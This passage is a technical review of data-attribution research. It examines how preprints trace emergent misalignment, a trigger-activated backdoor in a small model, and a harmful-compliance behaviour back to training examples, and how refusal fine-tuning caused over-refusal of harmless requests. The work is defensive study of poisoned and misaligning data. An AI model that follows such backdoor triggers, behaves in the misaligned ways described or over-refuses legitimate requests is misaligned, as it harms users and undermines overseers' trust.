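This is projection difference, which comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 preprint by Runjin Chen and others. Replacing the gradient with this difference rests more on analogy than on derivation. The gradient depends on how later layers turn the activation into predictions, whereas the difference includes anything that distinguishes the two responses, such as length or tone. Kowal and colleagues also make two sign errors in their equations. They drop the minus sign when they introduce Concept Influence, and they later treat the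 loss gradient as pointing towards the training response, when it points away. The errors cancel, so projection difference has the right sign.

The last step drops the model's own response and leaves only $v^\top a(p, y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call vector filter. This score ignores what the model would have written anyway. Suppose the training response to one prompt measures 5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own response measures 4.8. For another prompt, the figures are 3 and 0.5. Vector filter ranks the first example higher, but projection difference ranks the second higher, with a score of 2.5 against 0.2. Vector filter is a search for top-activating examples along a chosen direction, so only retraining can show whether its scores predict influence.

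| Method | What it measures | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for the test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation along $v$ for the test answers | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much further the training response extends along $v$ than the model's own | 142 |
| Vector filter | How far the training response extends along $v$ | 57 |

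The times for the gradient-based methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the full difference in time is larger. On these figures, Concept Influence is no faster than influence functions. Vector filter is 20 times as fast, and projection difference is only 8 times as fast because it has to generate a response to every prompt. In their online summary, Kowal and colleagues credit both with a speedup of over 20 times, which is true only of vector filter.

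### Filtering out emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods mainly on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

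Kowal and colleagues tested the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: political opinions, medical advice, program code and school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. The other half contained extreme or invented claims in the political dataset, dangerous advice in the medical one, security flaws in the code and wrong answers in the mathematics. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model again on the rest. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for the trait from 0 to 100. If a ranking is good, removing the highest-scoring examples should lower the trait score, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should raise it.

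The direction $v$ in these tests was a persona vector for "evil" or for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

| Model and trait | Main results |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the cheap methods often matched influence functions |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept Influence and projection difference beat influence functions on all four datasets, and projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice |
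| Llama, evil | The methods that use $v$ beat influence functions |
| Llama, sycophancy | The same, with vector filter doing especially well on opinions and medical advice |

Fine-tuning Qwen on the whole code dataset produced an evil score of only about 1, while fine-tuning it on a small subset with high influence scores produced about 10. Llama did not become misaligned after training on insecure code, so its results on the code dataset provide little evidence about which method is better at finding harmful examples.

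Kowal and colleagues suggest that projection difference did well on sycophancy because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. Training on a sycophantic response changes the model little if it would have written something similar, and projection difference is the only low-compute method that accounts for this.

In the preprint's abstract, Kowal and colleagues write that Concept Influence and its approximations achieve "comparable performance" to influence functions and are much more scalable. But in the body, they claim that Concept Influence performs better with the same amount of compute. The tests on emergent misalignment support this stronger claim, at least for these two models. The claim about scalability applies only to the approximations.

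When Kowal and colleagues compared the rankings, the three methods that use $v$ generally agreed more with one another than the two approximations did with influence functions. Concept Influence and influence functions had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice. These two methods share the same curvature estimate and differ only in the query, so the choice of query changed the ranking considerably.

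### When every example is harmful

Half of each dataset is harmless, so a method can do well just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. Kowal and colleagues compared four methods but did not include a simple classifier for harmful content, so it is hard to tell how much attribution adds beyond what such a classifier would achieve.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which every example is harmful. Their preprint, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, shares two authors with *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. They trained on each filtered dataset 12 times, with different starting weights and data orders.

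| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

Removing the 20% of examples that the classifier, WildGuard, rated most harmful made no significant difference. So harmful examples vary in how much they contribute to misalignment, and influence scores capture some of this variation that the classifier misses. But when Paulo and colleagues replaced half of the data with good advice, WildGuard could shift the misalignment rate about as much as influence scores. This mixture resembles Kowal and colleagues' datasets, so an ordinary content classifier might have done well on those too.

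The ranking also helped predict the effect of examples between its extremes. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Compared with a random group of the same size, the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential group lowered it by about the same amount. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order.

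They generated ten answers to each test question and, instead of using a concept vector, weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was above or below the average for that question. This largely cancels out what the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. Contrasting many answers is therefore another way to make a query capture behaviour rather than the wording of one text.

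Paulo and colleagues also compared gradients by cosine similarity, without any curvature. Filtering with EK-FAC worked only slightly better. This suggests that the first shortcut in the derivation above may do little harm when fine-tuning on data like this, although it isn't a direct test of Concept Influence.

They could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples for these properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from Qwen or Llama models generally worked less well than OLMo's own scores for filtering OLMo's data.

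### Real conversations and preference data

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), which contains more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. About 2–3% of the messages are toxic. They fine-tuned a model on the English part to follow instructions. They write that they chose Qwen2-7B because Qwen2.5-7B could already follow instructions well, but a figure caption gives the model as Qwen2.5-7B. With each method, they ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained only on those with the lowest scores.

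| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All examples | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, according to vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best overall. When models were trained on very small fractions of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better than influence functions on fractions above 10%. The differences in safety are small on a scale from 0 to 100. Vector filter selects examples for low evil scores, not for usefulness, so 5% of the data may have been enough mainly because the model needed little data to learn to follow instructions.

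Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradients are worth the extra computation when the training data look very different from the situations in which the bad behaviour appears, as when training on insecure code leads to evil answers to ordinary questions. When the training data contain the bad behaviour itself, as OASST1 does, looking for examples that activate the direction may be enough. This fits the derivation, since vector filter drops the part of the formula that links the training example to the test text. The results for Llama fit this rule less well, because vector filter did well on that model even for emergent misalignment.

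Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in the preprint *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, got similarly good results with a method closely related to projection difference. They studied preference training, in which a model learns to favour a preferred response to a prompt over a rejected one. For each of 378,341 examples, they subtracted the average activation on the rejected response from the average activation on the preferred one. They compared this difference with a direction for a bad behaviour that OLMo 2 7B had learned, which was complying with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction.

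Xiao and Aranguri repeated the whole preference training after modifying the 30,000 highest-ranked examples. Removing these examples lowered the rate of harmful responses from a little under 8% to 2.9%, and swapping their preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 1.7%. Both results were better than those of a gradient-based method and a language model judge. Ranking the examples cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

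Preference training suits this method well because each example already includes the two responses that the training contrasts. In ordinary fine-tuning, projection difference requires generating the second response. But the results cover only one behaviour, and the direction again came from averages of activations rather than an SAE.

### Gemma features as labels for the data

In one part of their analysis of emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues used SAE features to group examples after computing each example's influence on Qwen. The SAE came from one of Google's Gemma models. They call the model Gemma-3-9B, but Google released no Gemma 3 model of that size, so it was probably Gemma 2 9B. Each feature's group contained the examples on which its activation exceeded 0.1, and the group's score was the total influence of those examples.

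A high score therefore means that texts which activate the feature in *Gemma* had a large influence on *Qwen*. It doesn't show that Qwen represents the same concept, or that fine-tuning changed how Qwen represents it. The features are labels for the data, much like topics from a topic model. Kowal and colleagues chose SAEs for convenience and don't claim they are the best way to group examples.

In Kowal and colleagues' example, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The groups that most influenced this answer's loss included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Those that most influenced its "evil" activation included slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and almost all of their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. The labels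 make the ranking easier to understand, but they may mostly describe what distinguishes that half from the other, since the dataset was the one about political opinions, whose misaligned half contains many conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues add that the top group under Concept Influence had a score nearly 2,000 times that of the top group under influence functions. This ratio isn't meaningful, because a Concept Influence score estimates a change in activation while an influence function score estimates a change in loss, so the two have different units. If the same group of examples raised the activation along $v$ by 40 and lowered the loss by 0.02, the ratio would be 2,000. Doubling the length of $v$ would make it 4,000 without changing the ranking of the groups. A fairer comparison would use each method's own scale, for example by calculating what share of the total positive influence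 belongs to the top ten groups.

### Removing whole groups

Kowal and colleagues then tested whether removing whole groups changes the model. They removed the most or least influential groups from the opinions dataset until at least a chosen share of the examples was gone, and retrained Qwen on the rest. Ranking the groups by Concept Influence moved the evil score further in the expected direction than ranking them with influence functions.

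The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The top 20% of groups under Concept Influence contained about 70% of the examples, compared with about 50% under influence functions. Concept Influence also found more of the misaligned examples once they had removed more than half of the data. Only half of the dataset is misaligned, so removing more than that means removing harmless examples even with a perfect ranking. At 80%, at most 62.5% of the removed examples can be misaligned.

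This experiment is further evidence that the choice of query matters. It doesn't test whether the SAE features are useful, because both methods used the same Gemma features to form the groups. To test that, Kowal and colleagues would have to keep the influence scores fixed and compare the SAE groups with groups from another clustering method, or with removing the same number of examples one by one.

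### Crosscoder features as queries

Kowal and colleagues used learned features as the query in only one experiment, on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a very small model with 33 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to produce hostile or fully capitalised text when the prompt contained a particular marker, and to behave normally otherwise. They wanted to find the training examples responsible for this backdoor without knowing the marker.

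To choose the features, they used crosscoders, this time trained on several layers of one model rather than on several checkpoints. They started with a crosscoder trained on the original model and clean text, then switched to the backdoored model and to text that contained the backdoor. They made these two changes in both orders, with a crosscoder at each stage, and measured how far each feature's decoder direction turned at the final change. They kept the features that turned sharply in both orders. These features are sensitive to both the new model and the new text, so they are good candidates for representing what the model learned from the backdoor data.

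They then ranked training examples by their Concept Influence on these features. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) was 0.946 with features from the crosscoder that ended with the new text, and 0.912 with features from the other order. AUC-PR is 1 if every backdoor example ranks above every clean one, and would be about 0.5 for a random ranking, because half of the examples contained the backdoor.

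Kowal and colleagues also report a recall of 0.963 for the top 10 examples. Recall is the share of all backdoor examples that appear in the top 10, so it could only be this high if there were about 10 backdoor examples in total. They report recall for the top 50 too, which suggests that there were more backdoor examples than that and that the 0.963 is precision, the share of the top 10 that contained the backdoor.

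The high AUC-PR is encouraging because it shows that an unlabelled feature can lead to the relevant training data. But this was an easy case, since hostile and fully capitalised responses stand out from children's stories, and a simple search for unusual text might have found them. Kowal and colleagues compared the crosscoders with one another but not with other attribution methods, and they checked the rankings against known labels without retraining the model. They also don't specify which test texts they used for the gradients. If those texts contained the marker, it would have been easier to find. The analyst doesn't need to know the marker but does need a clean version of the model and clean text for comparison, so they must already suspect a particular round of training.

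### Features that cause misalignment and texts that activate them

Researchers could also use SAE features as queries in the larger models. In a preprint, Vetter and colleagues used SAEs for instruction-tuned versions of the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and for two Gemma models. They looked for features that were more active in misaligned models, which had been fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, than in models fine-tuned on harmless data from the same fields. They chose about 30 features per model, mostly by their labels, and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder column to the model's activations.

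Steering with about 20% of these features made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to make the assistant "evil" or uncensored, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. But how much a feature increased after fine-tuning didn't predict how well it worked for steering, so anyone choosing a feature as $v$ should test its effect first.

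Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misalignment. This is essentially vector filter with an SAE feature in place of a persona vector. The highest-ranked documents contained recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned. But when Vetter and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the same content as instructions and responses, fine-tuning on the result clearly shifted behaviour, even in other models.

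They conclude that the structure of the responses or the phrasing of model-generated text must matter as well as the subject. The matrix $M$ offers one possible explanation. A web story and a chatbot's answer may activate the same feature, but if the model processes them very differently, training on the story may barely affect the answer. Vector filter can't detect this because it doesn't use the test text. Computing Concept Influence for the same features on both the stories and the rewritten versions would be a good test of whether gradients can detect it. If they can, the rewritten versions should score much higher.

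## Which features carry a training example's influence on a prediction?

An analyst using Concept Influence has to choose a direction in advance, and so has to guess which concept matters. Two preprints start from the model's prediction instead. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) divides a training example's influence on a test question among the features active in the training example. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) fits a simple rule that predicts a model's behaviour from SAE features, then estimates how each fine-tuning example changes that rule.

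### Splitting the model at the autoencoder

Yu and colleagues want to find the parts of a training text that matter for a prediction, for example so that doctors can check medical advice against its sources. Grosse and colleagues had already scored individual tokens. A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens, whether or not the tokens are correlated. Each score estimates the effect of giving the loss on that token more weight. Yu and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that the scores are unreliable because they assume the tokens are independent. But the scores don't show what the model learned from a token's context, and they aren't available when the loss comes from a single label for a whole text. Features might help with both problems.

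The method inserts a TopK SAE at a middle layer, so that the later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Let $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the later layers, $r$ the SAE's code for the training example and $y$ the example's correct answer. The training gradient is then a function of the features:

$$G(r) = \nabla_{\theta_2}\,\ell(r, y)$$

If $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test question's loss and $s = H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, the training example's influence on that loss is $-s^\top G(r)$, the usual influence formula restricted to the later layers.

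Yu and colleagues hold the earlier layers and the SAE fixed, so the features' activations on the test question can't change. The scores measure only how the training example changes the later layers' use of those features. If fine-tuning made a "medical emergency" feature activate on more questions but left the later layers' response to it unchanged, the scores would not reflect any of that change. In the three-number example at the start, by contrast, all of the influence came from changes in the features' activations.

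### Giving each feature a share

To divide the gradient, we can imagine switching on all the features gradually, from zero to their actual values. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the code is $\alpha r$. Let $P(r) = s^\top G(r)$, so that the influence is $-P(r)$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$P(r) - P(0) = \sum_j r_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}(\alpha r)\, d\alpha$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's share. This way of dividing a quantity among its inputs is an established method called integrated gradients. The leftover $P(0)$ belongs to no feature. It arises because the later layers receive the SAE's decoder bias and produce some gradient even with every feature off.

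The integral needs derivatives at many points along the path. Yu and colleagues save compute by using only the derivative at the end, where $\alpha = 1$. Feature $j$'s influence score is then

$$\mathcal{I}_j = -\,r_j\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}(r)$$

A feature that is off gets a score of zero.

The fast way to compute these derivatives is to multiply the gradient $G$ by $s$ first, which gives a single number, $P$. One backward pass through the model then gives the derivative of $P$ with respect to every feature. The slow way is to nudge each feature separately, work out how the whole of $G$ changes, and multiply that change by $s$. $G$ has an entry for every parameter in the later layers, and an SAE with 2,048 features would need 2,048 passes. Both ways give the same scores, because $s$ doesn't depend on the training example's features and the order of differentiation doesn't affect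 a mixed second derivative.

Reordering the derivatives reduced the time for one training example and one test question from about 40 seconds to 2.2 seconds with Llama-3.2-1B, and from about 60 seconds to 4.4 seconds with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most of the remaining time is spent on the inverse Hessian, which Yu and colleagues approximate with an iterative method instead of EK-FAC. They estimate the curvature from batches of eight examples, which is still a small sample. With four or fewer, the estimate was so noisy that many scores fell to almost zero. They also score only the 1% to 10% of training examples whose gradients are most similar to the test question's.

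### An example with two features

Suppose the later layers consist of two weights, both equal to 1, so that the model's output is $r_1 + r_2$. The correct output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient with respect to the weights is the error multiplied by the features:

$$G(r) = (r_1 + r_2 - 2)\,(r_1, r_2)$$

If $s = (1, 0)$, then $P(r) = (r_1 + r_2 - 2)\,r_1$. For a training example with $r = (1, 2)$, the output is 3, the error is 1 and $P = 1$.

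The derivatives of $P$ are $2r_1 + r_2 - 2$ for the first feature and $r_1$ for the second. Along the path, the features have the values $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so these derivatives become $4\alpha - 2$ and $\alpha$. Their integrals from 0 to 1 are 0 and 0.5. Multiplying these integrals by the activations, 1 and 2, gives the exact shares.

| Feature | Activation | Average derivative along the path | Exact share | Derivative at the end | Approximate share |
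|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | 1 | | 4 |

The influence scores are the negatives of these shares. The exact scores are 0 and −1, and the approximate scores are −2 and −2. The approximate total is therefore four times the exact total, and the two features tie even though the exact method attributes all the influence to the second. So we can't read an approximate score as a percentage of the training example's influence, and the ranking of the features may also be wrong.

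The approximation fails because $P$ is nonlinear. The error and the values it is multiplied by both grow as the features grow. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, but Yu and colleagues don't report how far their scores are from the exact integral. Averaging the derivative over, say, 20 points on the path would take about 20 backward passes, which is feasible for a sample of examples.

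Even the exact shares depend on the method. Setting the first feature to zero would lower $P$ from 1 to 0, and setting the second to zero would lower it from 1 to −1, so by this measure the features contribute 1 and 2. When features interact, reasonable ways of dividing the total can give different results.

The toy model also shows what makes an approximate score large. If the output is $w^\top r$ for any weights $w$, then

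$$r_j\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j} = (w^\top r - y)\,s_j r_j \;+\; (s^\top r)\,w_j r_j$$

The first term depends on how much the feature's weight matters for the test question. The second term multiplies $w_j r_j$, the feature's activation times its effect on the output, by a factor that is the same for every feature. Our second feature gets its whole approximate score from this second term, so a feature can score highly simply because it matters for the model's output on the training example.

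### Does low correlation make features independent?

Yu and colleagues prefer features to tokens mainly because they consider features approximately independent. As evidence, they measured what they call orthogonality, which is how weakly pairs of coordinates correlate across a set of inputs. For Llama-3.2-1B on the science questions of OpenBookQA, they report:

| Representation | Average size of correlation | Pairs with a correlation below 0.1 |
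|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.121 | 64.9% |
| Activations before the SAE | 0.824 | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 0.008 | 98.7% |

An appendix gives 28.9% rather than 2.0% for activations before the SAE, without explaining the difference.

Sparsity alone should produce low correlations. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength and never together. They are dependent, because if one is on, the other must be off. Yet their correlation is only about −0.01, so they would count as nearly orthogonal. In the appendix, Yu and colleagues report training an autoencoder of the same size without sparsity, using a penalty to reduce correlations. Only 66% of its feature pairs had correlations below 0.1, which fits this explanation, although its activations spread over almost as many directions as the SAE's, as measured by stable rank (22.5 compared with 25.0).

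The 98.7% comes from an SAE with 16,384 features. For their influence experiments on OpenBookQA, Yu and colleagues chose a smaller SAE, for which the figure is 75.4%. It has 2,048 features, no more than the number of entries in the activation, and 256 of them (one in eight) are active on each token, so it isn't very sparse.

Uncorrelated activations are also different from orthogonal directions. Yao, Yu and colleagues state in a follow-up preprint, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (October 2026), that their training reduces correlations between activations but doesn't make the decoder directions orthogonal. Orthogonal directions wouldn't establish independence either. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found in simulations that concepts tended to get nearly orthogonal directions whether or not they depended on each other.

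Independence doesn't settle how to divide the influence. In the two-feature example, the shares are ambiguous partly because $P$ contains the product $r_1 r_2$, which would still be there if the features were perfectly independent in the training data. It would help if the later layers used each feature separately, but we can't tell from correlations between activations whether they do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality doesn't guarantee independent meanings or separate causal roles.

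### Removing and keeping features

Yu and colleagues tested their scores on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning the models to answer multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA by 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, so the models with the SAE behaved much like the originals.

For each test question, features were ranked by their average influence score over the retained training examples. In one test, the highest-ranked features were set to zero while the model answered the question. In the other, only those features were kept and the rest were set to zero. The ranking was compared with three others, based on how strongly features were active, how often they were active, and chance.

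The influence ranking did best in both tests, for both models and both datasets. Removing its top features lowered the score of the correct answer fastest, and keeping them preserved the most answers. Yu and colleagues show the comparison with the other rankings only as graphs, but they give figures for their own ranking with Llama on OpenBookQA:

| Features removed | Answers changed, SAE at layer 10 | Answers changed, SAE at layer 13 |
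|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 18% |
| 50 | 65% | 46% |
| 100 | 96% | 66% |
| 200 | 100% | 86% |

The highest figures are suspicious because a model that had lost all relevant knowledge and guessed at random among OpenBookQA's four options would still keep its original answer about a quarter of the time. If nearly every answer changes, the model may have lost the ability to answer in the required form. It may therefore need some of the top-ranked features to answer any multiple-choice question.

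The results show that the ranking finds features that matter for the answer, but not that a particular training example influenced the answer through those features. Yu and colleagues averaged over the training examples, which discarded the information about which example acted through which feature, and then changed the features on the test question. A simple check would be to compute the ranking from training examples selected for a different question. If that ranking worked just as well, the choice of training examples would hardly matter.

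There is also no comparison with an obvious baseline, which is to rank the features by activation multiplied by gradient on the test question. This baseline needs no training data. Shu and colleagues found that it clearly beats ranking by activation in the test on Gemma 2 9B described earlier, so beating a ranking by activation is weak evidence that training data helped. The comparison is also worth making because the influence score in the toy model contains a product of activation and gradient.

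Yu and colleagues also did not retrain a model. They argue that the usual tests of data attribution don't transfer to their method because those tests rank whole examples. But adding up the influence for a whole example gives an ordinary influence score, $-s^\top G(r)$, so researchers could remove the highest-scoring examples and fine-tune again. To test the shares of individual features, they could fine-tune only the later layers with one feature set to zero on chosen training examples, then compare the actual change in test loss with the predicted one.

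A follow-up by Yao and colleagues, whose team includes all three of the first preprint's authors, applies the same division to models that take both images and text, using EK-FAC for the curvature. On questions about images, removing the 256 features with the highest influence changed 38.3% of a Gemma model's predictions, while removing the 256 ranked highest by activation changed 8.3%. This experiment also tests features at the time of the prediction.

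Yao and colleagues also recomputed the rankings after removing the image from the input. In the most extreme case, the ranking of training examples nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between the original and new rankings. The feature rankings remained positively correlated, with correlations of up to 0.80. They take this to mean that the model keeps much of the same feature structure while relying on different examples. It could also mean that the feature ranking depends little on which training examples are influential, and the averaging in the first preprint makes this hard to rule out.

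### The Orion question

To show how the method could help a person, Yu and colleagues picked test questions that the model answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. One is about why the constellation Orion seems to change position in the sky. The most influential training example is a question about when the Earth's rotation makes stars appear to move across the sky.

Yu and colleagues then looked at which words in the training example activated its most influential features. Feature 1338, which they interpret as the physical mechanism, was active mainly on the words about the Earth rotating on its axis and on "across the sky". Feature 1835, which they interpret as the question's framing in time, was active on "Earth", "causes", "appear" and answer options such as "daytime".

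The retrieved question is clearly relevant, but the two questions share many words, so an ordinary text search might have found it. The interpretations of the features are based on the words in a single training example, without the tests on held-out texts that researchers normally use to check a label. Feature 1835 especially could have several other meanings. A case from the medical dataset MedQA is a little more convincing because the two questions have different answers, though they still describe similar symptoms. The test question is about which airways are narrowed in a child with breathing trouble, and the retrieved question is about a physical sign of severe asthma.

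The sign of the scores is also unclear. Yu and colleagues treat the Orion example's influence of 44.27 as support for the prediction, and write that positive scores mean the training and test gradients are better aligned. But their formula has a minus sign, so a positive score predicts that training on the example would raise the loss on the test question. Either the code leaves out the minus sign or the example is harmful according to the method. Repeating the example in fine-tuning would show which is true.

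Yu and colleagues repeat the usual warning that influence functions can't stand in for retraining. They also regard the highlighted words as less reliable than the scores for examples and features, because a feature can be active on several correlated words at once.

### A regression that stands in for the model's decision

Habibi and colleagues studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. They modeled this decision with a linear regression on SAE features, which they call a symbolic policy.

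They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on layer 10. To choose the layer, they computed a refusal direction at each layer, in the same way as the Qwen direction discussed earlier. Removing the direction at layer 10 stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful test prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. They then kept the 75 features whose average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differed by more than 0.1.

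Let $X$ contain the activations of these features on $n$ evaluation prompts, just before the model starts to answer. Let $Y$ contain the log-probability that each answer begins with "I can't". Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, gives

$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

A feature with a positive weight predicts refusal, and one with a negative weight predicts compliance.

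Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 fine-tuning pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a response. Half were refusals of harmful requests and half were ordinary answers to harmless ones. For each pair, they took a single gradient step and measured the changes in the features, $\Delta X$, and in the log-probabilities, $\Delta Y$, on the evaluation prompts. This leaves out the inverse Hessian, and with it the resistance of the other training examples. To first order, the weights change by

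$$\Delta W = U^{-1}\left[X^\top \Delta Y + \Delta X^\top Y - (\Delta X^\top X + X^\top \Delta X)\,W\right]$$

The $\Delta Y$ term is the effect of changed output probabilities, and the $\Delta X$ terms are the effect of changed features. The pair's overall influence score is the product $\Delta W^\top W$.

An example with one feature, two prompts and no penalty shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the activations are 1 and 2 and the log-probabilities of refusal are −2 and −4, so the weight is −2. A training pair then raises both activations by 10%, to 1.1 and 2.2, and the log-probabilities fall to −2.2 and −4.4. The changed probabilities alone would move the weight by −0.2 and the changed features alone would move it by +0.2, so it stays at −2 and the pair's score is zero, even though the model has become less likely to refuse either prompt. The method can miss such changes in refusal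 because it measures changes in the relationship between features and refusal.

Splitting the two effects explained one difference between the groups of pairs. Feature 2286 responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Both groups of pairs changed its activations by similar amounts, but the refusals of harmful requests had a larger effect on its weight because they moved the log-probabilities further towards refusal.

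The method can also list the features that one pair affects. A refused request for a violent story moved the weight of a violence feature towards refusal, as expected. It also moved the weight of feature 2286 towards refusal and the weight of a copyright-request feature towards compliance. Habibi and colleagues describe this as interference, where training on one subject changes how the model treats others. Some of the effect may instead come from the regression, which splits a prediction among correlated features, so a change in one can shift the weights of the rest.

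### How well the regression predicts refusal

The regression is only a useful stand-in if it predicts the model's decisions. Habibi and colleagues tested it on held-out prompts and compared its accuracy with always predicting the more common outcome:

| Evaluation prompts | Accuracy | Always predicting the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
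| Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

On the mixed prompts, the improvement of 1.6 percentage points is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts. A much simpler rule, predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one, does better. It would be right about 81% of the time, since the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones in the full evaluation set.

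One reason may be the choice of $Y$. About 88% of the model's refusals contain the "I can't" pattern, and the pattern's log-probability separates refusals from other answers only moderately well. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The regression predicts a refusal when its estimate of the log-probability exceeds about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion, but Habibi and colleagues report elsewhere that the average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts is 63%.

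The individual weights also need careful interpretation. Feature 2286 has a large negative weight even though it responds to potentially harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues found that the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with 43% overall, so the weight does seem to reflect a gap in the model's training. But in five of their six regressions, the largest positive weight belongs to a feature for general questions, which is negatively correlated with refusal. They explain this positive weight as a correction for the large negative weights of other features.

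Correlated features are a problem here because a regression weight can't show what a feature does by itself. The weights also varied with the evaluation prompts. When Habibi and colleagues drew three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, the Jaccard overlap between samples for the five largest weights ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. The difference in average influence between the two groups of training pairs also changed sign between samples. Larger samples gave more stable results, though they shared many of their prompts.

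### Retraining without the flagged pairs

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Habibi and colleagues retrained the model. They looked for misaligned pairs, meaning refusals that seemed to push the regression away from refusal and ordinary answers that seemed to push it towards refusal. But the influence score $\Delta W^\top W$ is positive when a pair strengthens the existing weights, whatever their sign, so it doesn't measure a push towards refusal.

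Feature 2286, for example, has a weight of −2.42 in the regression on mixed prompts. If a training pair raises that weight by 0.5, the feature becomes less predictive of compliance, which is a move towards refusal. But its contribution to the score is $0.5 \times (-2.42) = -1.21$, which Habibi and colleagues would count as a move away from refusal. Most of the largest weights are negative, so this mismatch could affect many pairs.

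The researchers removed pairs in two ways. The first used only the score, flagging a refusal if it scored lower than a typical ordinary answer and an ordinary answer if it scored higher than a typical refusal. This flagged 86 of the 200 pairs, compared with about 100 if the score didn't distinguish the groups at all. For the second, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals with unexpected scores. They removed a refusal if none of the ten features it affected most was both relevant to the prompt and moving in the right direction, which removed 34 pairs.

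A language model then judged the answers of each fine-tuned model to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Overall accuracy | Refusals that were justified | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 94.9% | 74% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 71.9% | 97% |
| 86 pairs removed by score | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96% |
| 34 pairs removed after review | 84.0% | 77.4% | 96% |

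Fine-tuning on all the pairs made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Removing pairs by score alone corrected one answer in 200. Removing them after human review raised accuracy by 4.5 points, or nine answers, but the model was still slightly less accurate than before fine-tuning. In a second evaluation, based on the probability of "I can't" for 5,000 prompts, the model fine-tuned on the reviewed set scored 86.7%, against 81.2% for the original model. But Habibi and colleagues had started every refusal in the training data with "I can't provide this", so a model could raise its score partly by learning the phrase.

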